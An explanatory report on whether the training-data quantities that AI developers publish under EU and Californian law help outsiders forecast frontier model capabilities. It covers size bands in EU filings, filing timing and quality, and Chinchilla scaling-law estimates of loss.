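# Can published training-data quantities help forecast what frontier AI models can do?

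## What a forecaster wants to know, and why data quantity might help

Training-data quantities are the amounts of text, imagery, audio and video that AI developers say they used to build a model. EU and Californian law now requires many developers to publish at least a rough amount. In the EU, they choose one of three broad size bands for each kind of data. Can an outsider who knows roughly how much data went into a model work out what the model will be able to do? The question matters most for frontier models, the most capable of their time, because some of their abilities, such as those in cyberattack or biology, could do serious harm.

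### How developers build a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every point in an enormous body of text, and the training software shifts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a predictor on a very large corpus, and says that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence it produces.

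Those other techniques make up post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards good attempts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

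Developers track pretraining by its loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text held back from training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model that has read "I" gives "really" a probability of 0.02, then gives "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.05 (these probabilities are made up). The error at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability: 3.91, 1.39 and 3.00. The loss on this sentence is their average, about 2.8. A second model that gives the first two words the same probabilities but gives "chocolate" 0.20 has a loss of about 2.3. Researchers also quote the loss as log-perplexity, or quote perplexity itself, which is the exponential of the loss. The first model's perplexity is about 16, which means it is roughly as unsure as if it were choosing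 among 16 equally likely words. The second model's is about 10.

Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that labs rarely share it. OpenAI published its loss trend only in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed sample of the company's own code. The 13 models can therefore be compared with each other, but not with other companies' models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that companies also cut text into tokens differently, which by itself changes the score.

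Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training. A common estimate for pretraining allows six operations for each parameter and each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on any one token and processed 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, so the notes to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* arrive at 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI models.)

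The simplest reason to expect data quantities to help is that tokens are one of the two variable factors in this product, which gives training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls compute a useful proxy for capability, and the EU's AI Act already uses it as one, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". A second reason is that loss falls in a fairly regular way as models train on more text, a pattern researchers call a scaling law.

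### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most public evidence about what models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Models soon approach the maximum score on a benchmark, which leaves a forecaster little room to extend its trend. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, against 25% for random guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI, which gives this history, puts the realistic maximum near 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

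The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method assumes that each model has a capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that the model's score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. When α(C − D) is 2 the score is 88%, and when it is 4 the score is 98%, so the same gain in capability raises the score less as a benchmark nears saturation. Fitting all the scores at once places models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports values for 264 models, leaving out any with fewer than four scores. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5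 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the index's launch, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. A single number can mislead, because a specialised model can be excellent in its field and still get a low ECI, and developers can tune models to the benchmarks.

### Why predict what one could test?

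People usually learn what a model can do by trying it, but outsiders often cannot. In December 2026 Anthropic published points on its loss and capability curves for three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model then on sale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Before Anthropic published those points, nobody outside the company could have run a benchmark on the three models. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. The measurements it offers there cover AI's share of research work, the oversight of AI agents, and how the company allocates compute, but not the amount of training data.

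Forecasts can also give people time to prepare. A regulator who must hire evaluators, or a hospital network that must patch its software, would rather learn of a likely jump in ability some months before a model's release than on the day itself. Even a rough forecast can help with that.

### Four things to forecast

The broadest forecasting target is the general capability of an unreleased model. The forecast would be an ECI value with a range around it, and it could be checked once the developer releases the model and others test it, which may never happen. The trend of the whole field gives only a starting guess, and improving on it requires information about that particular model.

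A score on a named benchmark is narrower and easier to check. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested six ways of predicting such scores for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Some of the methods predict the score directly from release date or compute. Others first predict a measure of general ability, such as the Elo rating that models earn when people compare their answers in pairs, and then use it to predict the score. But general ability doesn't fully predict benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their single scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The amount of code in the training data might therefore be more useful for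 forecasting a coding score than the total amount of data. Scores also depend on work done after training. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that took part in the Pimpale study, gives separate forecasts for agents with basic and with carefully optimised tools and prompts.

A forecaster can also fix the level of capability and estimate when a model will first reach it. Any developer may get there first, so one company's data figure is relevant only if that company is near the front. A small error in the estimated growth rate can shift the forecast date by a year or more. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 1.65 units would take about two and a half years at the fast end of that interval and more than three and a half at the slow end. Published data quantities would help if they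 gave early warning that the growth rate was about to change.

The question with the most at stake is whether a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. Developers set these thresholds in advance in their safety frameworks. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer might test for this by having novices carry out a harmless simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how many succeed. Because the question has a yes-or-no answer, the sensible forecast is a probability. A false alarm wastes evaluators' time, whereas a missed crossing can leave a dangerous model without safeguards. A signal is useful if it changes the forecast while a decision about safeguards is still open.

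### What makes a signal useful

Whatever the target, a signal must differ between the models the forecaster wants to compare. If every frontier developer ticks the same size band, the band cannot be used to rank their models. Exact counts can have the same problem. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by post-training V3, so both have the same pretraining count of 14.8 trillion tokens. In Epoch AI's fit of data up to December 2025, three models with that count have different ECI scores: 136.5 for the March 2025 version of V3, 139.3 for the first R1 and 141.7 for the May 2025 version of R1.

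A training-data figure can help a forecaster only if it is available before the outcome is known. A figure published on release day is late for forecasting that model's benchmark scores, which testers may have by the evening, though it could still inform a forecast about the model's successor. The timing is worse for models inside a lab. Epoch AI notes that its database adds models some time after training and never includes undisclosed ones.

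Accurate figures for AI models are hard to find. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels each record of compute, parameters or dataset size by its margin of error: "confident" records are accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within 10, and "speculative" ones to within 30, in either direction. Sometimes a developer says only that it used "trillions" of data points. Even the "confident" margin can be larger than the change from one model generation to the next. Alibaba trained Qwen2-72B on 7 trillion tokens and its successor Qwen2.5-72B, which is almost the same size, on 18 trillion, an increase by a factor of 2.6. Outsiders' estimates can also err in one direction. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP,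 according to 机器之心.

Passing those tests is of little use if the signal only repeats what the forecaster already had. The release date is easy to find and surprisingly informative. When Epoch AI plotted the highest ECI achieved so far against time, two straight lines joined in April 2024 fitted the 17 record-setting models with an R² of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit). The record rose by about 8 points a year before the join and 15 after it. A running record can only go up, which inflates the fit of any rising line, but the release date is still the baseline to beat. The Qwen pair shows how hard that can be. Qwen2.5-72B was trained on 11 trillion more tokens than its predecessor and scored 129.3 against 125.3. But it was also released fifteen weeks later, and the frontier rises by about four points in that time, so the release date alone could account for the gain.

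Other information could improve on forecasts based on release dates, because dates help predict the highest score so far but are a poor guide to other models' scores. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 nano on 14 April 2025 and o3 two days later. Their ECI values were 130.5 and 146.8, a gap larger than a year's progress at the frontier. A forecaster who knew only the dates would have predicted about the same score for both. The developer's earlier scores help here, as does knowing that a model is small and cheap. The fair way to judge a data figure is therefore to forecast past models' scores from the date and earlier scores alone, then again with the data figure added. This backtest should use only what was public at the time, and it would show whether adding the figure reduces the errors.

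### From the published figure to a dangerous capability

A data figure can reach a forecast only through several steps, and each can lose information.

A forecaster first has to estimate effective data from the published figure, meaning the amount of fresh text that would lower the loss as much as the data actually used. Developers may report unique tokens or tokens seen, which include repeats, and the two can differ widely. GPT-2's training set had roughly 11 billion tokens, but OpenAI did not report how many passes it made through them, and later papers give 12, 20 or 100. Epoch AI used 20 for its compute estimate. Going from 12 passes to 100 raises both tokens seen and compute about eightfold without changing the dataset. Filtering and synthetic data, which a model has generated or rewritten, make the published figure an even less reliable guide to effective data.

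The forecaster then has to estimate pretraining loss from effective data, which also requires the model's size and some idea of how efficient the developer's methods are. The next step is to predict benchmark scores from the loss, but those scores also depend on post-training, which the loss doesn't reflect at all. Raschka notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it tracks perceived performance. The final step is to predict a dangerous capability from benchmark scores, which means judging from exam questions whether a novice using the model could actually carry out the work.

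## What developers publish about the size of their training data

For most closed frontier models, the official figure for the amount of training data is one of three ranges that the developer selects on an EU form. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often also publish an exact token count. California asks developers for a number too, but accepts a general range.

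### The EU form

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act obliges anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The Act calls these companies providers, and the duty applies to open-source models too. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which has three size bands for each kind of data:

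| Kind of data | Smallest band | Middle band | Largest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |
| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |

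The upper limit of the middle text band is 10,000 times its lower limit, and the largest band has no upper limit. For text, a provider can instead give an approximate size in another unit. Sound that accompanies a video counts as video.

The Commission wants the size of the training data "after pre-processing and before the training", so providers count what remains after filtering. Because they add together all sources and stages, from pretraining to post-training, a forecaster can't separate web text from fine-tuning examples. Material that a model produces for itself during reinforcement learning doesn't exist before training starts, so it seems to fall outside the count.

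Providers may also leave out "dynamic datasets", presumably those that keep changing, such as a stream of user conversations. This could matter for a model like Grok 4.5, which xAI says it continuously refines on new data (*Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*, 2026). Leaving data out can only lower the reported size, so it is safest to treat a band as a minimum.

Disclosures for modified models may leave out the original model's training data, because a company that modifies a model already on the EU market only has to report the data it used for the modification. NVIDIA ticked the middle text band for a 12-billion-parameter vision model that it developed from an earlier language model, and that band may not cover the text used to train the earlier model. Mistral AI ticked the largest text band for its three-billion-parameter Ministral 3 and listed an older model, Mistral Small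 3.1, as a dependency, but readers can't tell whether the band includes the older model's data.

The rest of the form is mostly about where the data came from. Providers answer yes or no to whether they used public datasets, data licensed from rightsholders, private data from other third parties, their own web crawlers, user data, synthetic data or any other source. They must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of the same kind, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped by amount of content. The Commission does not ask how much data came from each source. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a provider that trained overwhelmingly on licensed data ticks the same box as one that used a single licensed dataset.

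The European Commission published the template for these summaries on 24 July 2025, and the duty to publish them took effect on 2 August. The Commission's AI Office could enforce the duty only from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

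### Nine filings side by side

The table below compares seven frontier models with two small open-weight ones: Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and SmolLM3-3B (three billion) from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The bands for Gemini 3 Pro come from *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* by Maynard, who keeps a public dataset of the filings.

| Model | Text (tokens) | Images | Audio (hours) | Video (hours) | Released | Summary dated |
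|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | over 10 trillion | over 1 billion | over 1 million | 10,000 to 1 million | 11 Dec 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | over 10 trillion | over 1 billion | over 1 million | over 1 million | 23 Apr 2026 | 29 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | over 10 trillion | over 1 billion | over 1 million | over 1 million | 3 Sept 2026 | 2 Sept 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | over 10 trillion | over 1 billion | not applicable | not applicable | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
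| Gemini 3 Pro | over 10 trillion | over 1 billion | over 1 million | over 1 million | Nov 2025 | 2 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | over 10 trillion | over 1 billion | over 1 million | over 1 million | 14 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | over 10 trillion | over 10 trillion tokens (with video) | over 10 trillion tokens | counted with images | 8 Apr 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Phi-4 | 1 billion to 10 trillion | none | none | none | 12 Dec 2024 | 24 Nov 2025 |
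| SmolLM3-3B | over 10 trillion | none | none | none | July 2025 | by Jan 2026 |

All seven frontier models are in the same size band for text as SmolLM3-3B. Only the quantity of video changes across OpenAI's three filings. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) puts video in the middle band, and the filings for the two later models put it in the largest.

Some developers' answers don't follow the Commission's template. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Muse Spark, reports audio in tokens instead of hours, and reports images and video together, also in tokens. The number of hours or images these figures represent depends on how Meta converts each medium into tokens. Microsoft (2025) reports "1 billion to 1 trillion tokens" for the fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning, a range that isn't in the template.

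Maynard thinks the questions about data sources distinguish providers better than the size bands do, and this looks right across the whole market. For example, the Swiss model Apertus-70B used only public datasets, and the image model Bria 3.2 used only licensed data. But frontier developers mostly give the same answers. In Maynard's comparison, Meta, OpenAI and xAI answer yes to all six categories covered, as does Anthropic in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

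Even yes-or-no answers need some interpretation. When asked about licensed data, OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" but added a box labelled "Other", with a note about its partnerships. It answered "no" when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" when asked whether it used data from its other services, and it gave ChatGPT and Codex as examples of those services.

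### How much the text band tells a forecaster

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in an answer, called entropy, is −Σ p log₂ p. Three equally common size bands would give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

In July 2026 Maynard compared 11 filings. Six were in the largest text band, five in the middle one and none in the smallest. A filing picked at random from that set therefore carries

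(6/11) × 0.87 + (5/11) × 1.14 ≈ 0.99 bits,

about as much as the result of a coin toss. Three of the five middle-band filings are for versions of Phi-4. Counting those as one model brings the figure down to 0.92 bits.

For the seven frontier models in the table, the probability of the largest band is 1, and log₂ 1 is 0. The text field carries zero bits. A forecaster who already expects every frontier developer to tick "over 10 trillion" learns nothing from seeing the tick. (A frontier filing in the middle band would be real news, but none of these seven is.)

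Much of the information in the wider set is about whether a model is a frontier model, which forecasters usually know already. Four of Maynard's 11 models are frontier models, so the chance that an unread filing belongs to one is 4 in 11. That chance rises to 4 in 6 if the filing is in the largest band and falls to zero if it is in the middle one. On average, learning the band provides about 0.44 bits of information about whether the model is a frontier model, but anyone forecasting the abilities of GPT-6 Astra already knows that it is one.

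The position of the boundary also produces odd groupings. Microsoft reports roughly 9.8 trillion tokens for Phi-4, and Hugging Face pretrained SmolLM3-3B on 11.2 trillion, a difference of 14% that puts them in different bands. Bria wrote "up to 19.2 billion tokens" on its form, which is about a five-hundredth of the Phi-4 figure but falls in the same band.

Comparing two of OpenAI's own models is a more direct test. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to cross its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists the same size bands for text, images, audio and video as the filing for GPT-6 Astra, so the published bands don't distinguish a model below that threshold from one above it.

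The two documents also differ in the dates of the crawled data, which run from about 2018 to December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and from about March 2013 to May 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI generated synthetic data for GPT-5.5 with models including GPT-5.4, and added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 for GPT-6 Astra. These details suggest that GPT-6 Astra had a broader collection of data and stronger models to write its synthetic data, but they don't show how large either change was.

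Finer bands would be more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier training sets range from 10 to 80 trillion tokens. Splitting that range at 20 and 40 trillion would give up to 1.58 bits of information, while the present form gives none. Maynard expects pressure for smaller bands to grow, because a form that can't distinguish 12 trillion tokens from 50 trillion gives regulators little information.

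### Why the bands are so broad

The European Commission chose the ranges deliberately and calls them "very broad". The AI Act directs it to take account of trade secrets and calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed". The summary is mainly meant to help people exercise legal rights, especially copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work. The Commission therefore requires specific details only where someone needs them for that purpose, and lets companies keep confidential exactly how they curate data and train models. Knowing whether a training set holds 15 trillion or 30 trillion tokens does little to help a photographer exercise those rights.

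A competitor might benefit from knowing a model's token count, because anyone who also knows the pretraining compute can calculate the model's size. A company that keeps its model size secret therefore has a reason to keep its token count secret too. This makes forecasting harder, since forecasters want the token count for much the same reason as competitors.

Critics mostly object to things other than missing figures for data size. Maynard reports that a coalition of 38 creator and rightsholder organisations was dissatisfied with the rules because they don't give rightsholders enough information to exercise their rights. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, written before the large developers had filed, that the training-data passages OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published did not remotely resemble what the template requires. A complete list of scraped websites would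 largely address the rightsholders' complaint, but it would not give forecasters a token count.

Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to withhold a full recipe than to withhold a somewhat narrower size range. A company that ticked "20 to 40 trillion tokens" would reveal its total only to within a factor of two, and nothing about its sources, filters or mixture. But the Commission designed the form for rightsholders, who have no particular reason to ask for narrower ranges.

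### When the figures arrive

Providers must publish a summary by the day they put the model on the EU market. Several large developers missed that date during the year before enforcement began. OpenAI dated its first summary for GPT-5.2 more than seven months after the model's release, and its summary for GPT-5.5 about three months after. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, is dated July 2026, but the model was released in November 2025. By the time these summaries came out, anyone could test the models, so the size bands in the summaries were no use for predicting their scores.

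Developers have been more punctual since the summer of 2026, but they have no legal reason to publish early. xAI dated its summary for Grok 4.5 six days before release, and Anthropic dated the one for Claude Opus 5 on release day. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, one day before the rollout began. A regulator or a hospital couldn't prepare for a model with new cyber abilities in one day, even if the summary had given a precise figure for the size of the training data. Developers also don't have to publish a summary for a model that they use only internally and never put on the EU market.

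One model's figure can help predict its successor only if the successor's figure is published in time or the developer reuses a training set of known size. The filing for GPT-6 Astra meets neither condition. OpenAI states that its disclosures about types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Because the largest band has no upper limit, the company could add a great deal of text to a later release and the statement would remain true. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, but by early December the AI Accountability Lab's tracker of the filings, *GPAI Training Transparency*, did not list it under either found or missing summaries.

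Other developers also use one document for several models. Google's document for Gemini 3 Pro also covers later models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. SpacexAI (formerly xAI) released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026 and updated its existing summary the same day. *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned Grok 4.5 and mentions additional data from users' work in the coding tool Cursor, but all four size bands stayed the same.

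The Commission's rules allow one summary to cover several models if its content would be identical for each. A provider that trains a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes its content. If the model is already in the largest size band, training it on more text does not change the band reported.

### Who has filed, and how well

There is no official register of summaries, so outsiders have to search for them. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, keeps the most extensive public list. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes how the group grades the summaries.

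An evaluator checks each summary against 242 small requirements, such as whether the provider has filled in its contact details. Each answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, multiplied by a weight for importance. A second person verifies the scores, and the group then averages them into grades for transparency and usefulness. Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while usefulness combines accessibility and how easily the intended readers can understand the document.

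In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents to grade, and none came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus had the best scores, 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 had the worst, 33% and 25%, although the evaluators weren't sure Microsoft meant its "Data Summary" as a filing under the Act.

The number of published summaries grew quickly as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August, when only one Chinese provider had published any. By early December the lab had found 80 and graded 64 of them, and DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had published summaries too. It could not find summaries for another 46 models that it believed should have them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna. The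 lab calls this analysis preliminary, and some of the gaps may have a legal explanation, such as a single document that covers several models.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

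In August, the lab complained mainly about vague language, hard-to-find documents, and the absence of the required lists of scraped domains. It accused most providers of trying to meet the law's formal requirements instead of its aims.

These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form. The evaluators compare the document with the template and have no access to the training data, so they can't tell whether the size band is accurate. A good grade also doesn't imply a precise quantity. Phi-4 scored 100% for usefulness on the section that includes the size band, although it received an F for usefulness overall. The AI Office can check whether a provider completed the template correctly, but Maynard describes every figure in the filings as self-reported and unaudited.

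### Exact counts, and what they count

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data on their websites. They must state the number of data points in their datasets, but they may give general ranges, and may use estimates for datasets that keep changing. A data point could be a token, an image or a whole document. On its transparency page, Meta answers a similarly worded question by saying that it generally trains its models on "trillions of tokens", where a token can also be a piece of an image. This is vaguer than the EU's largest band, which starts at 10 trillion.

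The useful numbers come from developers who publish more than they have to. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute ticks the largest text band and adds "17 trillion tokens". According to Maynard, the technical report for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives about 15 trillion tokens of text and visual data combined. The counts for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B are 14.8 trillion and 18 trillion. Together, these figures show some of the variation that the EU band hides. However, they come from open-weight developers and don't reveal how much data OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses.

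Even exact counts can measure different things. A developer may report unique tokens, tokens seen during training, or corpus size, which is the number of tokens in the dataset when training starts, including duplicates. For example, a corpus of 12 trillion tokens, 3 trillion of which are copies of text elsewhere in it, contains 9 trillion unique tokens. If the developer makes two passes through the whole corpus, the model sees 24 trillion tokens.

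A provider would put this corpus in the EU's middle band if it removed duplicates before counting, and in the largest band if it didn't. Neither band would give the 24 trillion figure that a forecaster needs to calculate training compute.

| Published figure | What it appears to count |
|---|---|
| EU size band | corpus size after filtering, for all stages of training |
| Apertus 1.5: 17 trillion | corpus size, since it appears in the EU size field |
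| SmolLM3-3B: 11.2 trillion | tokens seen in pretraining |
| DeepSeek-V3: 14.8 trillion | tokens seen in pretraining |
| Phi-4: 9.8 trillion | probably tokens seen |
| Kimi K2.5: about 15 trillion | text and visual tokens together, with repeats unclear |
| Meta: "trillions" | tokens of several kinds, with repeats unclear |

None of these figures is clearly a count of unique tokens, and the difference could affect the EU band for SmolLM3-3B. On its summary page, Hugging Face gives the training data as "10+ trillion tokens", which is close to the 11.2 trillion used in pretraining. If more than about a tenth of those 11.2 trillion tokens were repeats, the corpus held fewer than 10 trillion unique tokens and belonged in the middle band.

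Token counts also depend on each developer's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. The Commission invites providers to describe their method in an optional comments field. The Swiss institute used this field to name the tokenizer behind its count of 17 trillion tokens, while OpenAI wrote "N/A".

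## From token counts to pretraining loss

If two models differ only in how many tokens they were trained on, a forecaster can estimate the difference in their pretraining loss from the two counts, using a formula that DeepMind published in 2022. Real models differ in other ways too, and the formula gives a rough idea of how much those differences matter.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one formula to the final losses:

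L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind built to test its predictions.

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Some of it is unavoidable because language is partly unpredictable, so nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "I really like" will end. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, which falls short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training. The data term, B/D^β, is the penalty for stopping after D tokens. It shrinks slowly, since doubling the tokens removes 18% of it and halving it takes about 12 times as many tokens.

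*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the model sees each token once. A count that includes repeats therefore needs a correction before it is used in the formula.

The law also shows how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. Compute is about 6ND because processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this approximation against a full count for six models and found that the full count was between 1% lower and 10% higher. The approximation still works for newer models. For example, the model card for *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* lists a base model with 25 billion parameters, 628 billion tokens and a budget of 10²³ FLOP, and 6ND gives 9.4 × 10²².

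With a fixed compute budget, N can grow only if D shrinks. The loss is lowest where a 1% change in either would have the same effect, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Because α and β are similar, the best N and the best D both grow roughly with the square root of compute, and their ratio stays nearly constant. DeepMind found in its experiments that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

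That was far more text than developers were using. DeepMind had trained its earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. It used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

### The 2024 refit

The original constants contain a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while DeepMind's two other methods both gave roughly 20. DeepMind had not released the underlying data, so the Epoch AI team recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour.

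Fitting the same formula to those points gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These constants bring the best ratio back to about 20. DeepMind confirmed that its original fit was wrong because the fitting software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens and 16% at 10 trillion.

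The ratio of 20 has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the analysis after deliberately changing the inputs in various ways and still finds a ratio near 20.

### What the size bands mean in loss

The table gives the law's data term at the two boundaries of the EU's text bands and at 40 trillion tokens. The values are in nats, the unit of loss when researchers use natural logarithms.

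| Constants | 1 billion tokens | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | Range within middle band | Range within largest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.24 | 0.094 | 0.064 | 1.15 | 0.094 |
| Original, β unrounded | 1.12 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 1.04 | 0.081 |
| 2024 refit | 1.06 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 1.03 | 0.037 |

Two models of the same size at opposite ends of the middle band would differ in loss by more than one nat. A difference of 1.15 nats means one model's perplexity is about three times the other's. Above the 10-trillion boundary, even infinite text would lower the loss by less than a tenth of a nat, which would reduce perplexity by about 9% with the printed constants and 4% with the refit.

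Most of the middle band's range comes from datasets that are very small by current standards. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens accounts for 0.90 of the 1.15 nats, and GPT-3 was already trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020. Between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens, the data term falls by only 0.085 nats.

A tick in the largest band therefore implies that a shortage of text probably raises the model's loss by less than a tenth of a nat. An exact token count would add little, because going from 12 trillion tokens to 50 trillion, the pair Maynard used to criticise the form, lowers the predicted loss by 0.03 nats with the original constants and 0.014 with the refit.

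These differences are small but could still matter. With the original constants, the predicted loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is only 0.06 nats, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

### How far to trust the numbers

The boundary at 10 trillion tokens is 20 times the largest dataset in DeepMind's experiments, and 40 trillion is 80 times, so using any of the three rows of constants at those sizes means extrapolating. At 1 billion tokens, the data terms from the printed constants and the 2024 refit differ by only 17%. The printed constants give a data term about 2.5 times as large as the refit's at 10 trillion tokens and nearly three times as large at 40 trillion.

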